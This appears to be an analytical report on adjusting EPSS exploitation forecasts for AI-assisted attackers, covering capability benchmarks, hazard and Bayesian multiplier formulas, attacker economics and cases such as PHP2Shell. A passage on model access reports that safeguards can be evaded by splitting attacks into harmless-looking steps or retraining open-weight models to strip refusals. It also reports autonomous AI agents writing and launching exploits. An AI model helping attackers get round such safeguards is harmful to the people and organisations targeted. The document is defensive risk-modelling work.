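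As models improve, tests become less useful for comparing types of vulnerability, because a test can't show which type is harder once scores on all of them are near the maximum. When Anthropic released Mythos Preview, it found that no public test of exploit writing was hard enough for the model. Epoch AI suspects that models have also nearly reached the highest possible score on CyberGym, which asks them to crash programs using 1,507 old vulnerabilities.

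It is less clear whether the differences between types have narrowed. Pu and colleagues also tested a weaker setup, GPT-5.1 Codex with less time to reason. The stronger setup raised the success rate from 21% to 29% on race conditions and from 55% to 64% on other flaws, so the gap stayed at about 35 percentage points. ReproBench suggests that running unfamiliar firmware was still a serious obstacle for models from the first half of 2026, but it didn't include Mythos Preview, the best exploit writer in CAISI's comparison. The studies with results by weakness type all used weaker exploit writers than Mythos Preview. It is safest to treat their success rates as out of date and their ordering of race conditions, temporal errors and spatial errors as a reasonable starting guess.

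### Do EPSS and CVSS track what AI can exploit?

In *FORGE*, neither the EPSS nor the CVSS score was clearly related to how far the attack got. The rank correlation was 0.06 for EPSS and 0.02 for CVSS, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement, and neither differed significantly from zero. The success rate also barely varied with EPSS score or CVSS severity band.

This doesn't show that EPSS is wrong, because attackers ignore most flaws they could exploit. The test also included few CVEs with high scores, and its simplified applications left out much of what makes some targets harder than others, which would tend to make the results more similar across targets.

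AI can exploit about two-thirds of flaws at every score, but this doesn't show that it raises the risk equally for all of them. A multiplier depends on how much attackers' ability has changed, and these tests measure only what a model can do now. In a hypothetical example, attackers without AI can write exploits for 60% of the flaws in one group and 10% of those in another, and AI raises both figures to 70%. A test would give both groups the same result, although ability has grown by a factor of about 1.2 in the first and 7 in the second. Flaws that already have reliable public exploit code are like the 60% group, because attackers could exploit them without AI.

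The reverse can happen with flaws that the models do badly on. A 29% success rate on race conditions could be a large improvement if few attackers could exploit them before, or no improvement if the model succeeds only on those that skilled attackers would have exploited anyway.

Pu and colleagues come closest to measuring the change. They compared their AI system with SyzDirect, an older tool that tests the patched part of the kernel with automatically generated inputs. On a set of flaws that suits such tools, the AI system reproduced 57 of 85 (67%), while SyzDirect had reproduced 42 of the original 100. The average time for a success fell from nearly 12 hours to 17 minutes. The success rate therefore rose by a factor of about 1.6 and the speed by a factor of about 40. Neither factor can serve as a multiplier, because the comparison was with an automated tool rather than a skilled attacker.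 But if AI also improves attackers' speed more than their success rate, its main effect on such flaws may be earlier exploits, and most of the uplift would then fall in the first days after a patch.

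## From a model's ability to attackers' use of it

A model that can exploit a flaw raises the risk only if attackers want to use that flaw, could not easily exploit it before, and can still reach systems that have it. Capability tests don't measure how many attackers have the model, what those attackers could already do, or which flaws they want to use.

### Three conditions for an attack

One way to combine these conditions is to treat the hazard as a product:

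hazard = a × q × s

Here a is the number of attackers per day who take an interest in the flaw, q is the chance that an interested attacker has a working exploit, and s is the chance that this attacker finds a reachable, unpatched system. Suppose one attacker takes an interest every 50 days (a = 0.02), q is 0.05 and s is 0.7. The hazard is then 0.0007 per day, which gives a 30-day probability of about 2.1%.

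If a model raises q from q₀ to q₁ for a fraction f of attackers, and the rest stay at q₀, the new average is (1 − f) × q₀ + f × q₁. Dividing this by q₀ gives the multiplier for the hazard:

m = 1 + f × (q₁ ÷ q₀ − 1)

Neither f nor q₁ can be more than 1, so m cannot exceed 1 ÷ q₀. If attackers already have a working exploit 90% of the time, no model can raise the hazard by more than about 11% this way. If they have one 5% of the time, a model can multiply the hazard by at most 20, or by at most 4.8 if only a fifth of attackers get the model.

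The table applies the formula to three invented cases, with f = 0.2 and s = 0.7 in each.

| Case | Interested attackers per day | q₀ | q₁ | Multiplier | 30-day probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit already public | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.01 | 31.5% → 31.8% |
| Hard but valuable target | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 2 | 2.1% → 4.1% |
| Flaw that nobody wants | 0.00002 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 2 | 0.002% → 0.004% |

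The model improves attackers' chances equally in the last two cases, but only the valuable target becomes noticeably more dangerous. Even with 100,000 flaws of the kind they don't want, attackers would exploit only about four a month instead of two.

The formula assumes that all attackers start with the same q₀, which is rarely true. When they differ, the multiplier depends heavily on who gets the model. Suppose one attacker in ten can exploit the hard target half the time and the other nine never can. The average is still 0.05. If a model lifts the skilled attacker from 0.5 to 0.6, the average rises to 0.06 and the multiplier is only 1.2. If the model instead gives two of the nine unskilled attackers a 0.30 chance, the average rises to 0.11 and the multiplier is 2.2.

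Attackers also share exploits. Google reports that Chinese espionage groups have become quick at developing exploits and passing them to otherwise separate groups, which has shortened the time from disclosure to widespread exploitation. Suppose ten people each have a 5% chance of writing an exploit, and anyone who succeeds shares it with all attackers. Attackers then have a 40% chance of getting the exploit. If two of the ten get a model that raises their individual chance to 30%, the total rises to 67%, a multiplier of about 1.7, compared with 2 without sharing. Sharing makes the flaw much more dangerous, but AI increases the danger by a smaller factor because attackers were already more likely to have the exploit.

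### Why attackers keep using old exploits

Attackers' interest in a new flaw depends partly on what they already have. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, describe mass attackers, who want many victims and care little which ones. These attackers pay a large cost up front to develop an exploit and much less to keep using it. Meanwhile, the number of machines the exploit works on shrinks as people install patches:

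N(t) = N × θ × e^(−λt)

N is the number of target machines, θ is the share that have the flaw, and λ is the patching rate. An attacker whose exploit still works against enough victims has little reason to pay for another.

The model predicts that mass attackers will exploit only one flaw per software version, prefer flaws that are easy to attack, and take up new ones slowly. Allodi and colleagues found support for all three predictions in two million attack signatures recorded by Symantec. *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015), an earlier version of the work, used records from more than a million systems. In those records, one flaw accounted for the great majority of attacks on each software version, and an exploit lasted two years before a new one replaced it.

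The pattern of one flaw per version limits what AI can add. If a program has two equally useful flaws, an unpatched machine has both, so a second exploit reaches no machine that the first one misses. Even if a model writes the second exploit for free, the attacker gains nothing until a patch closes the first flaw and leaves the second open. This may be one reason attackers apparently ignored most of the additional flaws the Glasswing firms disclosed.

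However, these data are from long before AI could write exploits. AI reduces the up-front work that makes attackers stick with old exploits, so they should switch to new ones sooner. Attacking earlier also lets them reach more unpatched systems. Allodi and colleagues cite a study in which it could take more than six months for owners to patch 90% of vulnerable systems. If it takes 180 days, and the same share of the remaining vulnerable systems is patched each day, an attacker who needs 60 days to write an exploit can still reach 46% of the original systems, while one who needs five days can reach 94%. This doubling of potential victims would hardly change EPSS forecasts, because EPSS predicts whether sensors will record any attempt at all.

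Users of criminal forums show a similar preference for old flaws. TrendAI's *Old Vulnerabilities, New AI Era, Amplified Risk* examined English- and Russian-language forums from January 2023 to January 2026. About 70% of the exploits buyers requested were for flaws more than two years old. CISA's catalog included 31% of the flaws for which buyers wanted exploits and 68% of those for which sellers offered them. Old exploits keep their value because systems stay vulnerable to them. In February 2026, more than 270,000 internet-facing systems were still vulnerable to SMBGhost, a Windows flaw from 2020.

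Most buyers who named a price offered at least $5,000, although models in the 2025 tests wrote exploits for a few dollars each. Criminals may be paying for something those tests didn't measure, such as reliability, or few of them may have been using models to write exploits by January 2026. Without buying the advertised exploits, TrendAI, which sells vulnerability management, could not confirm that they worked.

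Attackers can also break in without exploiting a software flaw. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) argues that cheaper bug finding does not make attackers proportionally more capable, because using stolen passwords, phishing or known flaws often costs less than a new exploit. The paper cites Verizon's 2025 figures, in which 20% of breaches began with exploitation, 22% with credential abuse and 16% with phishing. If AI also makes phishing cheaper, some attackers may need exploits less.

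### Limited capacity and reallocation

After breaking in, attackers still have to find something valuable and turn it into money. If they can run only so many campaigns, AI may change which flaws they exploit without changing how many.

Suppose attackers exploit ten flaws a month, eight from an easy group and two from a hard group. AI doubles the hazard for the hard group and leaves the easy group alone, so without any limit they would exploit 8 + 4 = 12. If they still have time for only ten and cut back proportionally, they exploit 6.7 easy flaws and 3.3 hard ones. The multipliers are then 0.83 and 1.67 instead of 1 and 2. For low-probability flaws in general,

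effective multiplier = c × m ÷ m̄

where c is the growth in attackers' total capacity and m̄ is the average multiplier, weighted by how much exploitation each group had before (here 1.2). In this example the total hasn't changed, so a team that checks only the overall observed-to-expected ratio would see no effect of AI. Its scores would nonetheless be about 20% too high for the easy group and 40% too low for the hard group.

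Mosk found that attackers exploited about as many of the Glasswing firms' new flaws each month after the launch as before. This could be because attackers' capacity is limited, or because they didn't have the model yet. CISA's catalog has grown faster since August, which suggests that their capacity isn't fixed.

AI agents that run attacks on their own could raise c further. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, describes attackers moving from basic prompting to autonomous systems of several agents. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that one such system exploited already patched flaws without human input. This automation removes some of the human work that limits c, but one system is weak evidence about how much capacity attackers have gained overall.

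### Would AI make rarely used software worth attacking?

Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, expect attackers to take an interest in more programs. Developing an exploit costs about the same whether a program has a thousand users or a billion, so attackers have concentrated on popular software. If AI makes exploits cheap to develop, small and poorly maintained programs become worth attacking too.

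Suppose the cost of developing an exploit falls from $20,000 to $500. Exploiting a flaw that would earn an attacker $5,000 used to lose money and now makes a profit. The drop doesn't change whether attackers can profit from a flaw that would earn them $50,000, which was already worth exploiting, or $100, which still isn't. For flaws that become profitable, AI raises a as well as q, so the limit of 1 ÷ q₀ no longer applies. If interest rises tenfold and the average q doubles, the hazard rises by a factor of 20.

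Zhuo and colleagues add that AI agents don't need to succeed often. At $5 per attempt, an agent that breaks into one target in a hundred costs $500 per success, which is profitable if the average victim is worth more than that. This assumes that failed attempts have few consequences for the attacker beyond the computing bill. That is reasonable for criminals who attack thousands of small sites, but less so for spies who want to stay hidden.

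The argument is plausible, but it rests on economic reasoning, not on measured changes in what attackers target. Most of the evidence so far is against it. Greig reports that attackers in Google's data for January to August 2026 still focused on exposed business services and devices at the edge of company networks. Edge and security appliances made up 14% of the exploited flaws. In TrendAI's forum data, which end in January 2026, Apple and Microsoft products made up 72% of the requests.

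The attacks on OpenEMR within a day of disclosure show that attackers sometimes move quickly on specialised software. However, medical records are valuable, and there is no evidence that these attackers used AI. A shift towards obscure programs would also be slow to appear in public data, because few sensors can recognise attacks on them. A lack of reports is therefore only modest evidence that attackers still ignore such software.

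### Disclosed flaws and an AI-developed zero-day

Google attributes this year's growth in exploitation more to the rapid use of disclosed, high-risk flaws than to new zero-days, though zero-days still contributed about two-fifths of the increase in its monthly averages. Its analysts say only that it is "possible" that attackers find it easier to have AI models analyse patches, announcements and published demonstrations than to search for new flaws.

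Google's example, the BeyondTrust flaw, supports the point about speed better than the point about AI. The flaw gave access to a powerful administrative tool without a login, so attackers were highly interested from the start. Google saw six groups use it in the first week. Between them, they stole data and installed cryptominers, so the flaw suited attackers with different aims.

Rapid7 published exploit code on the fourth day, so the five later groups may well have had working public code. That would make their q₀ close to 0.9 and leave AI almost nothing to add. The first group attacked within four days and may have worked from the patch alone. If AI helped anyone in this case, it probably helped in the few days before public code appeared.

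In May, Google described criminals using AI to develop an exploit for a flaw that the vendor didn't know about. SiliconANGLE (2026) calls this the first confirmed case of its kind. The exploit was a Python program that bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular open-source administration tool. Google has high confidence that a model helped find the flaw and write the exploit, partly because the code included a made-up severity score. The criminals planned to attack many systems at once, but mistakes in their implementation probably interfered with this plan. Google told the vendor, which released a patch.

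These attackers got an exploit from AI that worked in principle, but they still struggled to use it. A successful lab test can likewise overstate q₁ for attackers who can't fix the model's mistakes. EPSS could not have forecast this case, because the flaw was not public when the criminals developed the exploit.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Two flaws in PHP, known as PHP2Shell, let attackers run code on a server without logging in. They caused widespread alarm because PHP runs about 70% of websites. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, explains that researchers had found several PHP bugs in 2024, but they stayed unfixed because nobody could exploit them. In 2026 the security team Calif developed working exploits with some help from AI. The PHP Foundation then spent months coordinating fixes with the largest web hosts before releasing the patches to everyone on 21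 October.

Attackers tried to exploit PHP2Shell immediately. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*, reports that Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts by 22 October, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked. Experts quoted in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow* (Greig, 2026) said that most of the published exploit code worked only in ideal lab conditions. Amazon had seen attempts as early as 17 October, four days before the patches came out.

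Early claims of success were unreliable. Greig reported on 23 October that Sophos had withdrawn one. *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) reports that Palo Alto Networks' research team withdrew another, about a European government agency. Better evidence came on 24 October, when a researcher at Perplexity reported that attackers had gained command-line access to several honeypots. CISA added both flaws to its catalog two days later.

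The first successful campaign to be described in detail targeted firewalls, many of which use PHP internally. Greig (2026), in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, covers the security firm Dream's findings on a suspected Chinese group. The attackers had adapted the exploit to one vendor's firewall, with separate settings for different software versions, and combined it with a Linux flaw to gain full control. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) reports that 25 servers were compromised and describes the exploit chain as AI-assisted. The monitoring firm GreyNoise had separately seen at least six successful exploitations by 29 October.

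By the end of October, the feared mass exploitation had not happened. *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress* (Arghire, 2026) reports that more than 22.6 million exposed systems were potentially vulnerable, but that attackers had not compromised any WordPress sites. In November, however, attackers combined the PHP flaws with another to break into Check Point gateways and install a wiper, a program that destroys data, according to *PHP2Shell Exploited in Destructive Check Point Gateway Attacks* (Arghire, 2026). On 3 December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the flaws had been a real emergency or the industry had overreacted.

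In terms of the model, interest was very high and millions of systems were reachable, but few attackers had an exploit that worked on ordinary websites. The chance of having a working exploit was higher for certain firewalls, probably because every customer runs much the same software on them, so an exploit adapted once can be used many times. One CVE can therefore have a low q for one product and a high q for another, which a single EPSS score cannot show.

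The outcome also depends on the definition of exploitation. EPSS counts failed attempts, so if its sensors detected the attacks, both flaws counted as exploited almost immediately. For an attempt-based forecast, q should be the chance that an interested attacker has something to try, whether or not it works. For a famous flaw, that chance is close to 1 as soon as anyone posts code. AI's multiplier for attempts can therefore be near 1 while its multiplier for successful break-ins is much larger.

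### Who can use the models

The value of f depends on how many attackers can use a capable model. For the hard but valuable target, the model raises q from 0.05 to 0.30, so the multiplier is 1.1 if 2% of attackers have the model, 2 if 20% do, and 5 if 80% do.

Anthropic kept f low in April by restricting the release of Mythos Preview, but since June the public version has relied on safeguards instead. Zhuo and colleagues argue that such safeguards fail against determined attackers, who can split an attack into harmless-looking steps. If attackers can download a model, they can also remove its refusals by retraining it on a small dataset, and the developer can't take the model back or update its safeguards. Zhuo and colleagues don't measure how many attackers use these methods.

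Safeguards could still lower the multiplier considerably. They probably work best against unskilled attackers, who may have the most to gain from a model. A skilled group can get around the safeguards or write the exploit itself. Requests involving n-days are also hard to filter, because a defender who wants to test a patch may make the same request as an attacker who wants to exploit the vulnerability.

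Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately, set a lower limit on how many attackers have AI help. They are still well behind the most capable models on the hardest exploits. Kimi K3 came out three months after Mythos Preview but scored far lower on CAISI's browser test, so it was more than three months behind by that measure. The gap is larger for full code execution, which is what attackers most want. Kimi K3 never achieved it, while the most capable models did on about half the flaws.

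Attackers who have only open-weight models may gain little against browser flaws like these, so the multiplier stays near 1 unless they can get a frontier model. But models from spring 2025 could already exploit many simple web flaws, and today's open-weight models are probably at least as good. The share of attackers with useful AI help may therefore already be large for simple web flaws but still small for browser flaws.

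The multiplier can also rise long after the capability first appears. In the example, if the share of attackers with the model grows from 2% to 80% over a year, the multiplier goes from 1.1 to 5 even if the best model doesn't improve. Restricted access gives defenders time to lower s by patching before that happens. But the time helps only if they install the patches, and 270,000 systems still lack the patch for SMBGhost after six years.

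## Estimating a separate adjustment for each group of vulnerabilities

A team can estimate the multiplier for a group of vulnerabilities from expert judgment or from counts of attacks. Experts can estimate the effect of AI models that attackers have only just obtained, but their estimates may be badly wrong. Counts are based on what attackers did, but a group may have only ten exploited flaws in a month. A team can also start with an expert estimate and correct it as the counts come in.

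### SaferAI's nine attack models

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, published a detailed set of such expert estimates in December 2025. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* models nine kinds of attack: invoice fraud by phishing, data theft with bought passwords, the sale of access to hacked networks, denial of service, ransomware against small companies and against large ones, sabotage of small and of large infrastructure, and espionage. For each, the expected damage per year is

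damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

SaferAI splits each attack into steps, using MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue of attackers' methods. It assumes that the attacker has to complete every step, so it calculates the chance of success by multiplying the probabilities of completing each one.

The model of ransomware against small companies illustrates how such numbers are calculated. SaferAI assumed that about 700 groups and individuals rent ransomware from its developers, and that about 200 of these are groups of around ten people. It then kept the 40% that target small companies, the 40% of those that both steal and encrypt data, and the 29% of those that get in through a software flaw, which left about ten groups. Each group makes about 200 attempts a year, with a 60% chance of getting in each time. It must then run its code (50%), gain administrator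 rights (70%), move to other machines (65%) and complete several easier steps, so about 6.4% of attempts succeed. At roughly $0.8 million per success, the damage without AI comes to $102 million a year.

To account for AI, SaferAI used two benchmarks, Cybench, which has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which has real flaws for which companies had paid bounties. SaferAI ranked the tasks by difficulty and asked experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve every task up to a given one. The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), defends the use of numbers by arguing that a claim that AI raises risk "significantly" is much harder to prove wrong than a numerical estimate.

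Nine cybersecurity experts, out of 43 invited, answered these questions for the small-company ransomware model. For every factor and task, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest values they found plausible, and their confidence that the truth lay in between. They then discussed their answers in a workshop and answered again, following a version of the Delphi method, a standard way to collect expert estimates in rounds. For the other eight models, SaferAI had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five different experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values. A simulation then drew values from each expert's ranges many times and multiplied them to get a distribution of damage.

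The simulated experts also gave estimates for the ransomware model. The table shows their most likely values, with the 5th to 95th percentiles in brackets. The figures without AI are SaferAI's own baseline.

| Ransomware against small companies | No AI | AI of late 2025 | AI that solves both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker groups | 10 (1 to 40) | 12 (4 to 58) | 18 (5 to 64) |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 (75 to 500) | 215 (71 to 588) | 250 (72 to 712) |
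| Chance of getting in | 60% | 66% (18% to 93%) | 77% (25% to 92%) |
| Damage per year | $102m | $103m ($9m to $1,749m) | $196m ($30m to $2,910m) |

The top of the damage range for late-2025 AI is about 200 times the bottom. The $102 million figure comes from multiplying best guesses, and the $103 million figure is the peak of a very lopsided distribution, so their similarity doesn't mean that AI made no difference.

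Late-2025 AI raised the expected damage in seven of the nine models. The largest rise was in phishing, which doesn't exploit a software flaw. Expected damage fell for espionage and for ransomware against large companies. SaferAI attributes these falls partly to the simulated experts, who expected current AI tools to hinder skilled attackers and gave narrower, more symmetric ranges than the baseline. The difference in ranges is a fault of the method and isn't evidence about attackers.

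Only the two ransomware models provide much information about EPSS scores. The attacks in the sabotage models also begin with a software flaw, but an undisclosed one, which EPSS doesn't cover.

### How far to trust the estimates

The human and simulated experts disagreed most about quantities such as the number of attackers, which are what matter here. The simulated experts' estimates of these quantities were often lower than the humans', by up to 70%, while their probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average. The differences multiply, so the humans' estimate of the rise in total damage could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

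The humans also disagreed with each other on questions that no benchmark can settle. Some argued that new groups would enter the market because AI removes technical barriers. Others replied that the hardest barrier is getting ransomware developers to accept a group as a partner, and that one developer, LockBit, had demanded a deposit of one bitcoin. Some expected many more attempts because AI speeds up the slowest work, such as writing exploits, but others doubted that groups would want the extra police attention.

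Benchmark results are also weak evidence of how much AI helps attackers. In SaferAI's data, the best agent solved five BountyBench tasks, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty out of 47. SaferAI converted this result into a single capability level, defined as solving the 14 easiest tasks and no others. The experts therefore estimated the effect of an AI model with quite different abilities from the real one.

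SaferAI also assumed that defences stay constant and that every attacker has unrestricted access to the AI model, and both assumptions push the estimates up. A team that takes a ratio from this work has to shrink it towards 1 to allow for attackers without that access.

SaferAI compared its baseline figures, which leave out AI, with real data. Its ransomware model implies that all such attackers together collect about $600 million a year in ransoms, which is reasonably close to the $813 million that the blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis reported for 2024. The report includes no comparable test of the increase due to AI, and SaferAI advises against using the exact numbers for decisions.

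Experts could instead estimate the total damage AI will cause directly. They could then account for things that multiplying separate factors leaves out, such as defenders spending more when losses rise. But experts who give only totals may have different kinds of attack in mind, and nobody would notice. Splitting the estimate into factors also helps when estimating a multiplier, because EPSS counts attempts and most of the factors in the damage formula can be dropped.

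### Work since December 2025

*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026), whose second author also worked on SaferAI's report, tested whether panels of simulated experts give sensible answers. The panels predicted an AI agent's score on a hacking benchmark from the scores of other agents. For the two strongest models tested, the predictions correlated closely with the true scores (0.91 to 0.98) and missed by about five percentage points on average. But the panels achieved this accuracy mainly by recognizing the agents. When the names of agents and benchmarks were removed, the correlation turned negative on two of the three benchmarks.

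Predicting a benchmark score is also much easier than predicting what criminals will do. Even so, the ranges that the simulated experts called plausible contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. A team that uses such a range should widen it.

Lorenz and Fritz also repeated SaferAI's ransomware study and traced one systematic gap between human and simulated experts to a question that was unclear about what to assume. Clearer wording brought the answers into agreement. Some apparent disagreement about AI may therefore come from reading the question differently. The largest remaining differences were in long-range extrapolations and open-ended counts, and the number of attackers is a count of this kind.

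*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), applies a similar approach to a much narrower threat. GovAI asked a small group of cybersecurity experts and forecasters what would happen if AI models that can write exploits for self-spreading, data-destroying worms became widely available. Their median estimate of expected damage for 2026 rose two- to fivefold, and their median probability of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more in damage roughly tripled. These estimates are conditional on wide availability, so they aren't forecasts of what AI will do. They also can't be used to multiply EPSS scores, because a single worm can cause billions of dollars in damage by exploiting one or two vulnerabilities.

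In September, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts to list the field's unsolved problems, including how to validate risk models and how to update them. The paper aims to clarify these questions without answering them. Several of its writers work at SaferAI.

SaferAI's "state of the art" is badly out of date because it rests on results available in October 2025. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks AI models can complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded that trend. Even at the February rate, task length would have grown about eightfold in the 14 months since October 2025, so the table's last column is probably a better guide to today's models than the middle one.

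### From expert estimates to a starting multiplier

Expert estimates like these can supply a prior, meaning a judgment of what the multiplier might be before anyone looks at the attack data. Because EPSS counts attempts, only the first two rows of the ransomware table matter here. Multiplying attacker groups by attempts, then dividing by the same product without AI, gives a ratio of about 1.3 for the AI of late 2025 and 2.2 for AI that solves both benchmarks. These ratios are rough, because multiplying most likely values isn't strictly valid and the human experts would have given higher numbers. They suggest that a doubling is a reasonable starting point for flaws where AI really helps, with a wide range around it.

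SaferAI's models can't supply a probability for a single CVE because they don't include particular flaws. The attackers in them use whichever exposed flaw they find. Some of the extra attempts may also reuse the same exploits on more companies, which adds no flaws to the exploited list.

### Setting up the groups

The first step is to choose a few groups and write down the rules for assigning CVEs to them before looking at the attack data. The rules should use only facts available when the forecast is made, such as whether working exploit code is public, and should put each CVE in exactly one group. If a change in these facts puts a CVE in a different group, it moves at the start of the next forecast period.

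The number of exploited flaws limits how many groups can be adjusted separately. If the scores predict ten exploited flaws in a group, chance alone typically moves the count by about three, or 32%. If they predict three, chance typically moves the count by about 58%. Capability tests suggest that AI helps less with race conditions than with other memory flaws, but a separate group for race conditions would usually contain too few exploited flaws to detect the difference.

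The second step is to give each group a prior multiplier based on how much AI improves attackers' chances and what share of attackers have a capable model. The access formula from the previous section calculates this multiplier, which was 1.01 for flaws with a public exploit and 2 for a hard but valuable target.

The third step is to calculate E and O for each group. E is the sum of the scores at the start of a 30-day period, and O is the number of flaws that attackers exploit during it. Both have to cover the same CVEs, so a team that leaves out flaws already under attack has to leave them out of both.

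A team without sensor data can use a catalog such as VulnCheck's for O, but has to scale E down first. For example, if the catalog listed one flaw in a group for every 50 that the scores predicted during the year before the change, the team divides the sum of the scores by 50 to get E. The multiplier then measures how much exploitation has changed since that year. It doesn't measure whether the scores were right to begin with, and it will be too high if the catalog now covers a larger share of attacks.

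### Combining the prior with the counts

The last step is a standard statistical calculation. Call the group's true multiplier m. If exploited flaws arrive independently, O follows a Poisson distribution, the usual distribution for counts of rare events, with mean m × E. The prior is a Gamma distribution, which covers positive numbers and has two settings, a and b. Its mean is a ÷ b. The prior's density is proportional to

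m^(a−1) × e^(−b × m)

and the probability of the observed count is proportional to

m^O × e^(−E × m)

Multiplying the two gives another Gamma distribution, with a + O in place of a and b + E in place of b. The new estimate is its mean:

multiplier = (a + O) ÷ (b + E)

A Gamma(4, 2) prior therefore has the same effect as having already seen four exploited flaws where the scores predicted two. Its mean is 2, and it puts a 90% probability on multipliers between about 0.7 and 3.9. Larger values of a and b with the same ratio represent more confidence.

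The Poisson assumption works well for low scores but badly for high ones, because a flaw with a score of 0.6 counts at most once, however often attackers exploit it. A team should put very high-scoring CVEs in a separate group, and can usually leave those scores unchanged.

### An invented example with three groups

All numbers in this example are invented. A team divides low-scoring CVEs into three groups:

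- Public exploit: working exploit code is already available. AI adds little, so the prior mean is 1, and the team is fairly confident of it.
- Hard but valuable: the flaw is in a product that attackers want to break into, but no exploit is public and writing one takes skill. The prior mean is 2, with a wide range.
- Latent flaws found by scanning: the flaws sat unnoticed in the code until defenders searched it with AI. AI might help attackers exploit them, but attackers may not want them, so the prior mean is 1, also with a wide range.

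The ranges in the table are 95% intervals.

| Group | Prior (a, b) | Prior multiplier | E | O | O ÷ E | New multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public exploit | (20, 20) | 1.00 (0.61 to 1.48) | 30 | 33 | 1.10 | 1.06 (0.79 to 1.36) |
| Hard but valuable | (4, 2) | 2.00 (0.54 to 4.38) | 10 | 18 | 1.80 | 1.83 (1.15 to 2.68) |
| Latent, found by scanning | (4, 4) | 1.00 (0.27 to 2.19) | 20 | 9 | 0.45 | 0.54 (0.29 to 0.87) |
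| All | | | 60 | 60 | 1.00 | |

For the hard but valuable group, the calculation is (4 + 18) ÷ (2 + 10), or 1.83.

If the scores were equally accurate for all three groups, chance would produce differences this large only about twice in 1,000 tries. A team that checks only the total would conclude that nothing has changed, because the scores predicted 60 exploited flaws and attackers exploited 60.

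Scaling the hazard by each multiplier changes a score of 0.05 as follows.

| Group | New score | 95% interval | After a uniform doubling of the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public exploit | 5.3% | 4.0% to 6.8% | 9.75% |
| Hard but valuable | 9.0% | 5.7% to 12.8% | 9.75% |
| Latent, found by scanning | 2.7% | 1.5% to 4.4% | 9.75% |

The uniform doubling is nearly right for the hard but valuable group and more than three times too high for the latent flaws. For a month that had 60 exploited flaws, it predicts almost 120, while the three separate multipliers predict about 61.

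The intervals are still wide. There is about a 31% chance that the true multiplier for the hard but valuable group is above 2, and it could also be only slightly above 1. The intervals also apply only to the group's average multiplier. Individual CVEs will differ from that average, so a score of 9.0% for one of them is right only if nothing else is known about how it differs from the rest.

The multipliers don't show what caused the change. A new criminal gang attacking the same eighteen products without using AI would have produced the same result, so it would be a mistake to report 1.83 as "the effect of AI".

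### How much the prior matters

The next table repeats the calculation with the same prior for every group.

| Prior | Public exploit | Hard but valuable | Latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 1.06 | 1.83 | 0.54 |
| Weak, no change: (1, 1) | 1.10 | 1.73 | 0.48 |
| Moderate, doubling: (4, 2) | 1.16 | 1.83 | 0.59 |
| Strong, no change: (20, 20) | 1.06 | 1.27 | 0.73 |
| Strong, doubling: (20, 10) | 1.33 | 1.90 | 0.97 |

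Weak and moderate priors lead to similar estimates, because even one month of data outweighs them. With a strong prior, the estimate for the hard but valuable group depends on the forecaster's starting belief. A sceptic who starts at (20, 20) would raise a score of 0.05 to 0.063, while someone convinced of a doubling would raise it to 0.093.

Neither SaferAI's work nor its successors justify a strong prior that AI has doubled the risk, because the human and simulated panels differed too much on quantities and nobody has tested their answers against real attacks. A strong prior of no change is easier to defend for flaws with a public exploit.

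If two people on a team disagree about a prior, they can run the calculation with both. The disagreement matters only once the results lead to different patching decisions, and in that case another month or two of counts will usually bring the results closer together.

### Attacks that come in clusters

Flaws often aren't exploited independently of each other. Attackers began using five OpenEMR flaws within a day, and a Poisson calculation counts these as five separate pieces of evidence that medical software has become more dangerous, even though they may all reflect one attacker's decision.

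A team can estimate how strong this clustering is from older data. For each past month, the team squares the difference between the observed and expected counts, then divides by the expected count. If the scores were right on average in those months and the flaws were independent, these values should average about 1. If they average 3, the counts have about three times the variance of a Poisson distribution, and 18 exploited flaws provide about as much information as six independent ones.

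The simplest correction is to divide both O and E by this number before combining them with the prior. For the hard but valuable group, that gives (4 + 6) ÷ (2 + 3.33), or 1.88. The estimate barely changes, but the 95% interval widens from 1.15–2.68 to 0.90–3.20. The interval now includes 1, so the risk may not have changed.

Counting one CVE in several months causes a similar problem. Attackers who use a flaw in March tend to use it in April too, so the second month adds little new evidence. It is safer to count each CVE only in its first full period in the group.

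### Groups chosen after seeing the data

The groups have to be chosen before looking at the exploitation counts, because a group can look alarming by chance. Suppose a team sorts its CVEs into 20 groups by vendor, each with ten expected exploited CVEs, and the scores are exactly right. Any one group has only a 1.4% chance of reaching 18 or more, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does is about 25%. An analyst who picked out that group afterward and attributed the excess to AI would estimate a multiplier of at least 1.8 when the true value is 1.

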